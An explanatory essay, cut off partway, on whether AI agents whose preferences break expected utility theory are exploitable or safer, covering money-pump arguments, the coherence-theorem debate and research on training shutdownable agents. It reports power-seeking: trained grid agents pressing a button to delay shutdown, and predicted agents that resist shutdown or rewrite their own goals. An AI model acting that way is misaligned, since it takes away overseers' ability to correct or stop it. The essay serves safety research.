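# Whether non-expected-utility preferences in AI agents signal danger or offer safety

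## What counts as a violation of expected utility theory?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. On this account, a rational agent ranks gambles by their expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent wants it. Economists and philosophers developed the theory for people, and AI safety researchers have used it to predict what artificial agents, systems that pursue goals with little human supervision, will do as they become more capable. A violation of the theory is a pattern of choices that could not come from maximising expected utility, whatever utilities the agent assigned to the stated outcomes.

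In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents to produce such a pattern. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins until shutdown, which they could delay by stepping on a button. They chose at random between a short run and a long run when each had a coin worth 1. They still chose at random when the long run's coin was worth 2, even though they reliably took the 2 over the 1 when both lay on long runs. Some see a result like this as a warning, because an agent whose choices fit no utility function is open to exploitation and so will probably revise itself into a consistent maximiser whose goals nobody has tested. Others see it as a safety feature, because an agent with no preference about when shutdown comes has no reason to give up anything to delay it.

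The second reading has a corresponding training proposal. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). Such agents care how well a run of a given length goes, but have no preference between runs of different lengths.

Thornley and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the evidence for the pattern, which is that they trained a separate agent for each grid, so no single agent made all three choices. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing the pattern in a single agent. It reports on one small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned on written descriptions of the grids. On all 1,000 new prompts, the long run offered the better coin, by 1 to 25 points. The model chose the short run 564 times and the long run 436 times, and it always took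 the best coin available for the length it had chosen. Its randomness on each prompt averaged 0.966, on a scale where a fair coin toss scores 1, so the nearly even totals did not come from firmly picking "long" on half the prompts and "short" on the rest. A direct test would also need to hold one option fixed while improving the other, which Cullen and colleagues did not do.

### The four axioms and what the theorem proves

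The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its best-known foundation in the 1940s. They started from an agent's preferences over lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Write X ≽ Y for "the agent likes X at least as much as Y", X ≻ Y for a strict preference, and pX + (1−p)Z for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, a forum post of 2023, sets out the four axioms in this form:

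| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries | For all X and Y: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Transitivity | Comparisons chain together | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into both sides leaves a preference standing | If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z, for every Z and every p between 0 and 1 |
| Continuity | Nothing is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be outweighed | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z |

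The theorem is an equivalence. An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a real number, such that

X ≽ Y exactly when Σ p_X(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o)·u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in lottery X and the sums run over all outcomes. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with temperature scales. Since the equivalence runs in both directions, breaking any one axiom is enough to put an agent outside the theory.

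The theorem proves less than people often assume. It does not require the agent to calculate anything; a thermostat-like device with no notion of probability could satisfy the axioms over a small set of options. As EJT stresses, the theorem also includes no claim about exploitation. Showing that a violator is liable to become a money pump, an agent whose own preferences can lead it through a sequence of offers to a loss, requires a separate argument with its own assumptions.

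### One violation for each axiom

Completeness fails when an agent has a preferential gap. In EJT's example, someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. They may still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg, even though they prefer the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. If a lack of preference means equal utility, no utility function can represent these preferences. The two gaps require u(egg) = u(album) and u(egg + $1) = u(album), so u(egg + $1) = u(egg), but the preference for the extra dollar requires u(egg + $1) > u(egg). The coin-collecting agents' preferences have the same structure, with the short run in place of the album.

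Cyclic preferences violate transitivity. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the example of an academic in 1955 who is offered three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only a little salary. But she prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in salary matters more to her than the difference in rank. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). Each comparison is sensible by itself, so cycles like this are easy to fall into.

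The best-known violation of independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 asked people to choose one bet from each of two pairs. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) uses it as a benchmark for theories of risk. The chances of each prize are as follows.

| Bet | $0 | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
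| C | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| D | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

Most people prefer A to B and D to C. Written out in utilities and simplified, the preference for A over B means

0.11·u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0),

and the preference for D over C means the reverse inequality. The structure is easier to see if one splits off the shared part. Let L be a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Then A is an 11% chance of a sure million and B an 11% chance of L, each topped up with an 89% chance of $1 million. C and D are the same two things topped up with an 89% chance of nothing. Independence does not allow the topping to change the verdict, and for most people it does.

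Continuity fails when an agent gives one concern absolute priority over another. Suppose an agent first minimises the chance of deleting a user's file, and considers money only to break ties. Let X be "file safe, $2", Y "file safe, $1" and Z "file deleted, $0". The agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z. It also prefers Y to a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise, for any p below 1, even 0.999999. No utility function can reproduce this, because the gamble's expected utility approaches u(X) as p approaches 1. Since u(X) is greater than u(Y), the gamble must have a higher expected utility than Y when p is close enough to 1.

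All four examples depend on a fixed list of outcomes. A subject in Allais's experiment might protest that getting nothing after turning down a certain million feels worse than ordinary nothing. If "nothing, with regret" is listed as a separate outcome, the choices fit a utility function after all. Gustafsson points out that if anyone may split outcomes as finely as they like, every sequence of choices becomes consistent and the axioms exclude nothing. He proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Applying this rule requires already having a view on what it is reasonable to care about, and with an AI system such views are part of what is in dispute. An evaluator therefore has to settle the list of outcomes before scoring any answers, and any violation is relative to that list.

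### Preference as steady choice

Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour in their experiments on shutdown. An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would deterministically choose X when offered the two, and it lacks a preference if and only if it would choose between them stochastically (with some randomness). They set aside other possible meanings of the word, such as feeling happier about X, representing X as more rewarding or judging X to be better. They do so partly because behaviour is what matters when the worry is an agent that resists shutdown, and partly because their definition matches how we talk about people. We tend to say that someone who picks X over Y 60% of the time has no real preference between them.

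Some economists use another behavioural test, under which an agent lacks a preference if it sticks with whatever it already has. Cullen and colleagues object that many choices have no status quo to stick with. They use the stochastic definition mainly because it helps them prove that the agent will not give anything up to change how long it runs. The proof also assumes that a competent agent will not give anything up to shift probability between two options when it has no preference between them.

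An agent that chooses randomly between X and Y may be indifferent between them or may have a preferential gap. It is indifferent if it likes each at least as much as the other (X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X), and it has a gap if neither holds. Only a gap violates completeness, but a single random choice doesn't show which of the two the agent has. The difference appears when one option gets slightly better or worse, which decision theorists call sweetening and souring. EJT contrasts the egg and the album with two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. Anyone who was indifferent between the pots will choose the one that gets an eleventh bill. Any sweetening, however small, is enough to create a preference where there was indifference, but some sweetenings leave a gap in place. This test assumes that indifference is transitive, as Thornley and colleagues state openly.

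The definition is also strict. Taken literally, it means an agent that chose X in 99 cases out of 100 would lack a preference, and language models usually sample their answers with some randomness. Distinguishing a gap from noise takes more than one sweetened offer, and a later section explains how to do it.

Economists who test language models often use the same terms with different meanings. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures "completeness" as the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on the menu, and takes an even split between two labels as what an indifferent model should produce if it has no bias towards the first option. A model with gaps everywhere could get a perfect score on that index by always naming an option. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, test all four axioms and report the share of decisions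 that comply. That figure combines gaps with cycles, but the two schools disagree about gaps in particular. Anyone comparing results therefore has to check which kind of completeness each test measured.

### Two things called risk aversion

An agent can choose between $40 for sure and a 50% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $50 on average, so an agent that takes the $40 gives up $10 of expected money to avoid the risk. Many people would do the same, and an agent could make this choice whether it follows expected utility theory or violates it.

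In the first case the agent has diminishing marginal utility, meaning each extra dollar matters less to it than the one before. Suppose its utility is the square root of the money. The sure $40 then has a utility of about 6.3, and the gamble has an expected utility of 5, half of 10. The agent takes the $40 and obeys all four axioms. Economists nearly always mean diminishing marginal utility when they speak of risk aversion. A bounded utility function of wealth, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, is also consistent with the axioms.

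In the second case, the agent values every dollar equally but gives extra weight to the worse outcomes. Rank-dependent and risk-weighted utility theories describe such agents by letting an outcome's weight depend on its rank as well as its probability. In a simple version, the value of a gamble with two outcomes is the worse outcome plus the possible improvement multiplied by a function of its probability. If that function squares the probability, the 50% chance of $100 is worth 0 + (0.5)² × 100 = $25, and the agent again takes the $40.

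Both agents value the gamble exactly as much as a sure $25, its certainty equivalent. Their choices differ when the same third prize is mixed into both options. Suppose a coin toss pays $100 on heads and gives the agent its chosen option on tails. The agent now chooses between an even chance of $40 or $100 and a three-quarter chance of $100. The square-root agent still prefers the first option, which has an expected utility of about 8.2, compared with 7.5 for the second. The risk-weighted agent switches to the second, because it values the first option at 40 + (0.5)² × 60 = 55 and the second at (0.75)² × 100 = 56.25. It violates independence because mixing the same prize into both options reversed its preference.

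Writers sometimes confuse risk aversion about money with risk aversion about utility. Clatterbuck and colleagues say that expected utility maximisation requires strict risk neutrality, which is true for gambles over utility but not for gambles over money. In their example, Nate and Kate both value a fashionable restaurant more than twice as highly as a dull one, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table there. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant and Kate books the dull one. If those values are utilities, Kate violates the theory. But as Clatterbuck and colleagues note, one could object that she values reliability and that the utilities assigned to her were wrong.

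Both kinds can appear in one system. Tak and colleagues fitted the choices of a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, with one parameter for the curvature of utility and a separate curve for the weighting of probabilities. In the model's neutral state, both utility and probability weighting were nearly straight. When a prompt told the model to act afraid, utility became more curved and probability weighting bent sharply. Expected utility theory allows the first change but not the second. However, the model also refused nearly every gamble under that prompt, which makes it hard to tell how much each change contributed to its caution.

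### Power-seeking

Both schools want to prevent power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep resources, options or control, including by resisting shutdown, because these serve many goals. EJT describes the usual prediction that expected-utility maximisers are likely to acquire power and resources, and to fight attempts to shut them down or modify their goals. The motive for resisting shutdown, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), is that many agents plausibly think they can do more good by staying in operation.

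The word "because" in the definition excludes an agent that values staying switched on for its own sake, even though that agent would also resist shutdown. The definition doesn't mention utility functions or axioms, so whether an agent seeks power is a separate question from whether it violates expected utility theory. Thornley and colleagues give about the smallest possible example of power-seeking in their grids. Alongside the agents that chose run lengths at random, they trained ordinary agents that were rewarded for coins but not for running longer. In the main grid, a short run could reach a coin worth 2 and a long run could reach a coin worth 3, and the ordinary agents learned to press the button that delays shutdown almost every time.

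## Can an agent that violates the theory be exploited?

The warning about violations depends on the claim that they expose an agent to losses. A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent into a dominated strategy, a course of action that leaves it worse off, by its own preferences, than another it could have taken. If every agent that violates the theory is vulnerable to a money pump, a capable agent has a reason to stop violating it.

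Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* contains a pump, or something close to one, for each of the four axioms. In every case the agent knows all the coming offers from the start. This condition matters because any agent can lose money if it doesn't know what offers are coming, even one that obeys the theory. EJT describes an agent that passes up an item because it expects a better version next, and then finds only worse versions on offer. The agent's beliefs were wrong, but its preferences may be consistent.

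### Cycles

In an example from Gustafsson, an academic in 1955 prefers a full professorship to an associate one, an associate professorship to an assistant one, and an assistant professorship to a full one. She holds a contract for the full professorship, and the dean sells her a series of swaps. She pays $20 to switch to the assistant contract, $20 to switch to the associate contract, and $20 to switch back to the full one. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer her the same swaps again.

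She lost the money by judging each swap in isolation. Suppose she instead uses backward induction, working out what she would do at the last choice and reasoning back from there. If she reached the third swap, she would accept it and end up with the full professorship but $60 poorer. She would rather keep the assistant contract, having paid only $20, so she would decline the second swap. The first swap therefore gets her the assistant contract for $20, which she prefers to what she has, so she accepts it and makes no further trades.

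The dean can get round this by rearranging the offers. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* presents a pump for agents that look ahead, and Gustafsson's book uses one in which accepting any offer ends the sequence. With the dean's prices, the offers are:

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Swap the full professorship for the associate one.
3. Swap the full professorship for the assistant one.

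If she reached the third offer, she would take the assistant post. So at the second offer she would be choosing between the associate and assistant posts, and she would take the associate post. The first offer is therefore a choice between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate post. She prefers the full professorship by more than $20, so she pays. She could have kept her contract for nothing by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson adds that if her preferences stay the same when every option gains a little money, a longer sequence can make her pay more than $1,000,000.

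This pump works only if the academic is willing to pay at least something for what she prefers and uses a modest form of backward induction. Every move that backward induction recommends ends the sequence, so she has to trust her later judgement only at points she could reach by choosing sensibly. Older pumps also required her to trust it after she had made a mistake.

The other assumptions are philosophical. Gustafsson holds that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept for free. He also holds that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force you to choose irrationally in even one possible situation, however unlikely. Finally, he assumes that what it is rational to choose at a given point depends only on what you can still reach from there, not on offers you have already passed. He calls this Decision-Tree Separability.

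Transitivity also rules out milder patterns than a full cycle. Someone who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in coffee and two, or between two and three, may be indifferent within each pair yet prefer three lumps to one. Gustafsson turns these preferences into a cycle by attaching small monetary losses to some of the options. The person now prefers one lump to two lumps with a loss of 1 cent, prefers that to three lumps with a loss of 2 cents, and still prefers this last option to one lump. But an agent can also violate transitivity by preferring X to Y and Y to Z while having a gap between X and Z. To exclude violations that contain gaps, Gustafsson has to assume completeness.

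### Gaps

Suppose an agent holds a Fabergé egg and has a preferential gap between it and a wedding album, and the gap survives a change of a dollar or two on either side. In the souring form of the completeness pump, a dealer offers to swap the album for the egg, then offers to return the egg for the album plus $1. Neither trade goes against the agent's preferences, but together they leave it with the egg and $1 poorer, when it could have just kept the egg. An agent that decides each offer by tossing a fair coin makes both trades one time in four.

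In the sweetening form, the dealer again offers the album for the egg, but will then give the egg plus $1 for the album. EJT uses this case against a policy suggested by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, under which an agent trades only for something it strictly prefers. An agent following this policy refuses the album and keeps the egg, which protects it in the souring form but forfeits the extra dollar in the sweetening form.

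Neither form forces a loss, since the agent could have chosen differently at every step without acting against a preference. Gustafsson acknowledges in his book that the souring form is also a poor way to make money, because the dealer may end up with an egg in place of an album.

By Gustafsson's standards, the missed dollar in the sweetening form is even weaker evidence of irrationality. Suppose someone offers $1, then $2, then $3 and so on forever, but anyone who accepts every offer must return all the money and pay a fee. An agent that obeys all four axioms has to stop somewhere, and wherever it stops, it gives up a larger sure sum. So Gustafsson doesn't treat forgoing a sure gain, by itself, as a sign of irrationality.

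To get a pump that does force a loss, he uses four offers. The agent holds the egg, and accepting any offer ends the sequence:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album less $1.

At the fourth offer, the agent might accept or refuse. At the third, refusing the album could leave it with the album less $1, or at best with the egg, which it doesn't prefer to the album. A cautious agent therefore takes the album. This makes the second offer a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and the agent might choose either. If it refuses the first offer, it might end up with the egg less $2 and can't get anything it prefers to the egg less $1, so it accepts and pays $1 to keep its own egg.

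The caution in this argument comes from a rule against passing up an option for a later choice that might leave you with a worse version of it and can't bring you anything you prefer. Gustafsson derives the rule from the souring pump. Swapping the egg for the album and then taking the egg less $1 is irrational as a sequence, so he argues that one of the two choices must be irrational. By separability it can't be the second, because the egg is no longer available and the agent has no preference between the remaining options. So the first choice is irrational, whatever the agent does next. Without separability this derivation fails. The pump also works only on agents that look ahead, since an agent that takes offers one at a time has no reason to pay $1 for an egg it already has.

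### Allais preferences and absolute priorities

Most people prefer Allais's bet A, a certain $1 million, to bet B, which carries a 1% risk of winning nothing. But they prefer bet D, a 10% chance of $5 million, to bet C, an 11% chance of $1 million. Gustafsson's book describes a money pump that uses only these two preferences. With small fees, it works as follows.

A fair coin decides which bet the agent will hold: C on heads, B on tails. After the toss, a dealer will offer a swap for $2, from C to D on heads or from B to A on tails. The agent would accept either swap, because it prefers the new bet and $2 is trivial next to these prizes. Before the toss, however, it sees no benefit in the swaps. With or without them, it has a 45% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 5% chance of $5 million, and swapping takes $2 off every outcome. So if the dealer offers to withdraw the swaps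 for $1, the agent pays, because it foresees that it would otherwise pay $2. Whatever happens, it ends up $1 poorer than if it had refused every offer. An agent that doesn't look ahead will decline to pay the $1 and then pay $2 after the toss.

The agent is paying to stop itself from making a choice it foresees. How much it will pay depends on how strongly it violates independence. Suppose the risk-weighted agent will get $100 if a coin lands heads and a 50% chance of $100 if it lands tails. It values this prospect at $56.25. If the coin lands tails, a dealer will offer $40 for the remaining gamble, and the agent knows it will sell because it will value that gamble at only $25. Before the coin toss, the agent therefore expects an even chance of $40 or $100, which it values at $55. It would pay up to $1.25 to keep the dealer away.

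Besides foresight and separability, the money pump for Allais preferences needs only the mild principle that a gamble gets worse if every prize shrinks and the chances stay the same, which risk-averse agents can also accept. The full independence axiom is harder to establish because it also excludes an agent that prefers one option to another but becomes indifferent once a third prize is mixed into both. Gustafsson assumes completeness and transitivity to cover that case.

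Gustafsson's argument for continuity is only "almost a money-pump argument". Suppose the agent that puts a user's file before any amount of money holds a gamble that almost certainly leaves the file safe and pays $2, but has a one-in-a-million chance of losing the file and paying nothing. The agent will pay 50 cents to remove the risk, and would pay the same if the risk were one in a trillion. A seller can therefore collect a fixed fee for giving up almost nothing. But the agent gets something it cares about in return, so this isn't a dominated strategy in the strict sense. Gustafsson grants that the principle he needs, which forbids arrangements arbitrarily close to pure exploitation, may be less plausible than the one against pure exploitation.

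### What the "coherence theorems" prove

Writers on AI safety have often claimed more than Gustafsson does. They refer to "coherence theorems", supposed proofs that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless its choices can be represented as maximising expected utility. EJT quotes more than a dozen papers and posts that make such claims, and argues that no such theorems exist.

Several of the results that these writers cite are representation theorems, including the von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems. These theorems link a set of axioms to a utility function, and none of them includes a claim about losses. Savage's theorem differs from von Neumann–Morgenstern mainly in deriving the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given.

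Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that guarantees a net loss. But these arguments constrain the agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Cox's theorem is also about degrees of belief, and it doesn't involve losses.

The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the claim that agents lose out by violating expected utility theory. It says that a policy for acting on observations avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. However, the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent with incomplete preferences must lose anything.

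EJT traces the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Omohundro, who tried to derive expected utility theory from the avoidance of vulnerabilities. According to EJT, Omohundro overlooked completeness and continuity, and mistook the absence of cycles for transitivity.

The remaining arguments, money pumps, depend on premises that one can deny. EJT also points out that Gustafsson defends the claim that rational preferences satisfy the axioms, whereas the warning about AI requires a prediction that sufficiently advanced agents will satisfy them. Gustafsson's separability assumption is only that an agent's past choices don't affect what it is rational to do now. The prediction requires a different assumption, that advanced agents will actually ignore their past choices, and EJT sees no good reason to expect that.

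### A policy for agents with gaps

EJT proposes that an agent with gaps should follow a policy of never choosing anything it strictly disprefers to an option it has already turned down. In the souring pump, an agent that swaps the egg for the album has turned down the egg. The egg less $1 is worse than the egg, so the agent refuses the second trade and keeps the album.

The policy also blocks Gustafsson's four-offer pump. An agent that has refused to pay $1 can't later pay $2, and one that has refused the album can't later accept the album less $1. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to the egg or the album, so the agent has no risk left to insure against and no reason to pay.

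EJT proves that the policy never makes such an agent act against its preferences. Suppose the agent has given up X and now faces a choice between P and Q. The policy forbids P because the agent prefers X to P, so the agent must take Q. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred P to Q. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer X to Q. An agent that foresaw being left with two options worse than X would never have given up X. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming and that it can reason backwards.

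Taken literally, the policy does not help in the sweetening pump. An agent that refuses the album at the first offer has not previously turned down the egg plus $1, so the policy allows it to keep the egg. The agent needs to apply the same idea to future options, by never settling for one option while it can still get another that it strictly prefers. This rules out keeping the egg, because the agent could get the egg plus $1 by taking the album first. Once it has the album, it may keep it or trade it for the egg plus $1, and neither is worse than the egg by its own preferences.

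A commenter on EJT's post pointed out that the policy, as first worded, can forbid a sensible trade. Suppose an agent chooses a lottery ticket over $10, the ticket loses, and someone then offers $9 for the worthless ticket. The policy would forbid taking the $9, because $9 is worse than the $10 the agent turned down. EJT agreed, and limited the policy to cases where the agent has learned nothing new about uncertain outcomes since its earlier choice. Under the revised policy, the agent may take the $9. It still ends up with less than it turned down, but that is bad luck and gives it no reason to revise its preferences.

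EJT also argues that if completeness lacks a compelling money pump, so do the other three axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for them assume completeness. This is true of the axioms in their full form, but the pumps for strict cycles and for Allais preferences don't assume completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences that also has a strict cycle can therefore still lose money to the dean.

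### What it costs to stick to a plan

Following such a policy is a form of resolute choice, which means making a plan at the start and keeping to it. Resolute choice can protect cyclic agents too. The academic could decide at the outset to refuse all three of the dean's offers, and she would keep her contract and her money. But at the third offer, she would have to turn down an assistant professorship that she strictly prefers to her contract. She would also have to refuse it under EJT's policy, because the assistant post is worse than the associate post she has just refused. His proof doesn't apply to her, since it relies on transitivity. The album owner had no preference between the album and the egg less $1, so it can refuse the trade without turning down something it prefers.

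An agent with Allais preferences is in the academic's position. It can save its $1 by resolving before the toss to refuse both swaps. On heads it must then keep bet C although it prefers D, and on tails it must keep bet B although it prefers A. The risk-weighted agent would have to keep a gamble it values at $25 when offered $40 for it.

Gustafsson's book divides resolute choice into six forms and rejects them all as answers to money pumps. He considers it irrational for an agent simply to act against its own preference. If the agent changes its preferences to fit the plan, the pump fails, but the argument against the original preferences succeeds because the agent had to abandon them. If the agent binds itself in advance, it uses an option that wasn't in the original problem and that an exploiter could charge for. In two other forms, the agent values keeping to its plan for its own sake,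 either as a second-order preference or as part of the outcome. Gustafsson replies that a plan is a sunk cost once the reasons for it have lapsed.

The sixth form, in which the agent keeps to its plan as long as it doesn't prefer to depart from it, is the one that matters for gaps. Gustafsson accepts that this form never requires acting against a preference, and that it would block his argument for completeness if rationality required agents to follow it. But he can't see what would be irrational about departing from the plan. An agent that planned to keep the egg and is now offered the album less $1 has no preference between the two. Its reason for avoiding the album less $1 was that it could still have had the album, and it no longer can.

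This may be a good reply about rationality, but it does little to support the prediction about AI. EJT only has to show that an agent with gaps in its preferences can follow the policy and has a reason to, because the policy saves it money without making it act against those preferences. A particular system might not follow the policy, however. A model that chooses at random each time, regardless of what it has already turned down, can still lose the dollar.

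Some writers reject separability altogether. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, an essay on a personal website, appeals to "updateless" decision theories, in which an agent considers how its choice affects its counterparts in other branches of the decision tree. It argues that some decision problems reward this way of choosing. If so, agents with cyclic or Allais preferences could also defend keeping to a plan, though they would still have to make choices they would reject in a one-off decision.

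### Petersen's theorem

EJT's argument shows how one policy handles money pumps for completeness, while Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves more general results. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it is both unexploitable and opportunistic. An unexploitable agent's preferences never force it into a sure loss. An opportunistic agent also never takes a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences permit but don't require it to. This standard is stricter than Gustafsson's, since an agent that misses out on the dollar in the sweetening pump fails to meet it.

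The results concern agents that follow the Dynamic Strong Maximality rule. At each point, the agent rules out any available plan that is unacceptable by its preferences. It may then pick any remaining plan that no other remaining plan strictly dominated at an earlier point. In the souring pump, the agent won't carry out the plan that ends with the egg minus $1, even after it has given up the egg, because that plan is worse than keeping the egg. In the sweetening pump, the agent rules out keeping the egg at the start, because that is worse than trading for the album and then for the egg plus $1. The backward-looking part of the rule only breaks ties, so it never requires the agent to act against a preference.

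The main condition is strong acyclicity, which means that no chain of options, each at least as good as the next, may lead back to its starting point if any step is a strict preference. This condition is weaker than transitivity and allows gaps, but it excludes the academic's cycle. Under certainty, an agent that satisfies it avoids compelled losses even if it never looks ahead. To avoid the other losses too, the agent needs the rule and some foresight.

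What else the theorem requires depends on how the agent plans:

- An agent that picks its favourite plan afresh at each point, without predicting whether it will later depart from it, is invulnerable under certainty. Under uncertainty, the result also requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. That condition fails if, for example, someone predicts the agent's later choice and acts on the prediction.
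- An agent that uses backward induction is invulnerable under certainty and under uncertainty, even without that condition on probabilities. The rule's tie-breaking clause matters here, because Petersen shows that backward induction with a simpler version of the rule can still let the agent miss a sure gain.
- A resolute agent never carries out a plan that was worse than another at the start, so the result follows directly.

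The theorem applies to finite decision trees. For trees that involve uncertainty, it represents the agent by a set of pairs, each containing a probability function and a desirability function that averages over outcomes in the usual way. It therefore does not cover an agent that weights probabilities as the risk-weighted agent does. It also leaves open whether an agent that keeps following the rule will gradually come to act as if it had no gaps in its preferences.

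### Replies from the critics

In the comments under EJT's post, habryka objected that the cited results are obviously theorems about coherence, and that denying this is like saying there are no impossibility theorems about voting because Arrow's assumptions don't always hold. EJT replied that the theorems exist, but that none of them shows that every agent outside expected utility theory will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. Habryka offered no counterexample to that narrower claim. But the complete class theorem does give an agent a strong reason to act like an expected-utility maximiser if its preferences are already complete and transitive.

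habryka also found completeness a reasonable thing to expect, and asked for a concrete case of a highly intelligent, useful system without it. One commenter replied with several scenarios, among them a system that finds it too expensive to compare every pair of options and one that learns incomplete preferences by imitating people. Another objection was that an advanced agent would think harder about the egg and the album until it knew which it preferred. That is plausible when a gap comes from a lack of thought. It is less clear why more thinking should close a gap that developers trained into the agent on purpose, as in the proposals for making agents accept shutdown.

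Charlie Steiner and a commenter named Lucius objected that decision theory is about behaviour, and that an agent following EJT's policy will look from the outside as if it had complete preferences. EJT replied with an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but it may be getting exactly what it wants if it cares about sequences of trades. Nobody can predict that it will change its behaviour without first specifying what its preferences are about. Once that is specified, an observer can detect gaps in its preferences from its choices. EJT conceded that after a wide enough variety of past choices, an agent following the policy would have to act as if its preferences were complete.

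One commenter noted that even an agent with cyclic preferences can escape every money pump by refusing any trade that would complete one, so an agent that is vulnerable to a pump won't necessarily lose money. The table shows what the agent would have to give up to avoid the loss in each of the cases above.

| Axiom violated | What happens if the agent takes each offer as it comes | Can a policy prevent the loss? | What the policy costs |
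|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness (a gap) | It may lose $1 in the souring pump or miss $1 in the sweetening pump, but nothing forces it to | Yes: never settle for less than an option already turned down or still within reach | No preference; the agent needs memory and foresight |
| Transitivity (a strict cycle) | It loses $60 on each round of the dean's swaps | Yes: refuse every offer and keep to that plan | A strict preference: it turns down a contract it likes better than its own |
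| Independence (Allais preferences) | It pays $2 for a swap that leaves its overall chances, as seen before the toss, unchanged | Yes: decide before the toss to refuse both swaps | A strict preference: it keeps bet C over D, or bet B over A |
| Continuity (an absolute priority) | It pays a fixed fee to remove a risk, however small, which is close to exploitation but not strictly a dominated strategy | Yes: refuse to pay when the risk is small enough | A strict preference: it accepts a risk it would rather pay to remove |

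## Would such an agent turn itself into an expected-utility maximiser?

An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid the pumps for completeness without turning down anything it prefers. An agent with cyclic or Allais preferences can avoid its losses too, but only by refusing things it wants. The warning about AI predicts that a capable agent won't settle for either arrangement and will get rid of the violation itself. This prediction has five premises:

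1. The violation costs the agent something, by its own preferences.
2. A capable agent notices the cost.
3. The agent can change its own preferences.
4. It removes the cost by becoming an expected-utility maximiser.
5. The goals it ends up with are not the ones that anyone tested.

The fifth premise makes this a safety problem, since developers might test one agent thoroughly and then face a different one. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that is cautious only because its utility function is bounded, since such an agent has no violation of expected-utility theory to remove.

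Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces the argument to two papers by Omohundro, from 2007 and 2008. In the early version, an AI with exploitable preferences has a reason to rewrite itself, and it can do so more easily than a person can because it consists of code. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in *Sufficiently Optimized Agents Appear Coherent* (2015) and *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities* (2019). As the 2015 title suggests, the agent no longer has to rewrite itself, because the optimisation could also come from its developers or from competition.

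### A contract between subagents

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell 2023) gives the fullest argument that an agent would fill the gaps in its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell credit the idea to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Wentworth had earlier defended the opposite view, arguing that a market of utility-maximising traders is safe from money pumps but doesn't itself maximise any utility function, because it passes up some sure gains.

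Soares recounts his reply in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. A market with two traders receives two offers. In the first, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. But if they accept both and Alice then gives Bob a pepper, each ends up with one more pepper. Soares expects smart traders to find some such arrangement. He also expects that very capable AI systems won't pass up free gains, though he grants that many existing systems do.

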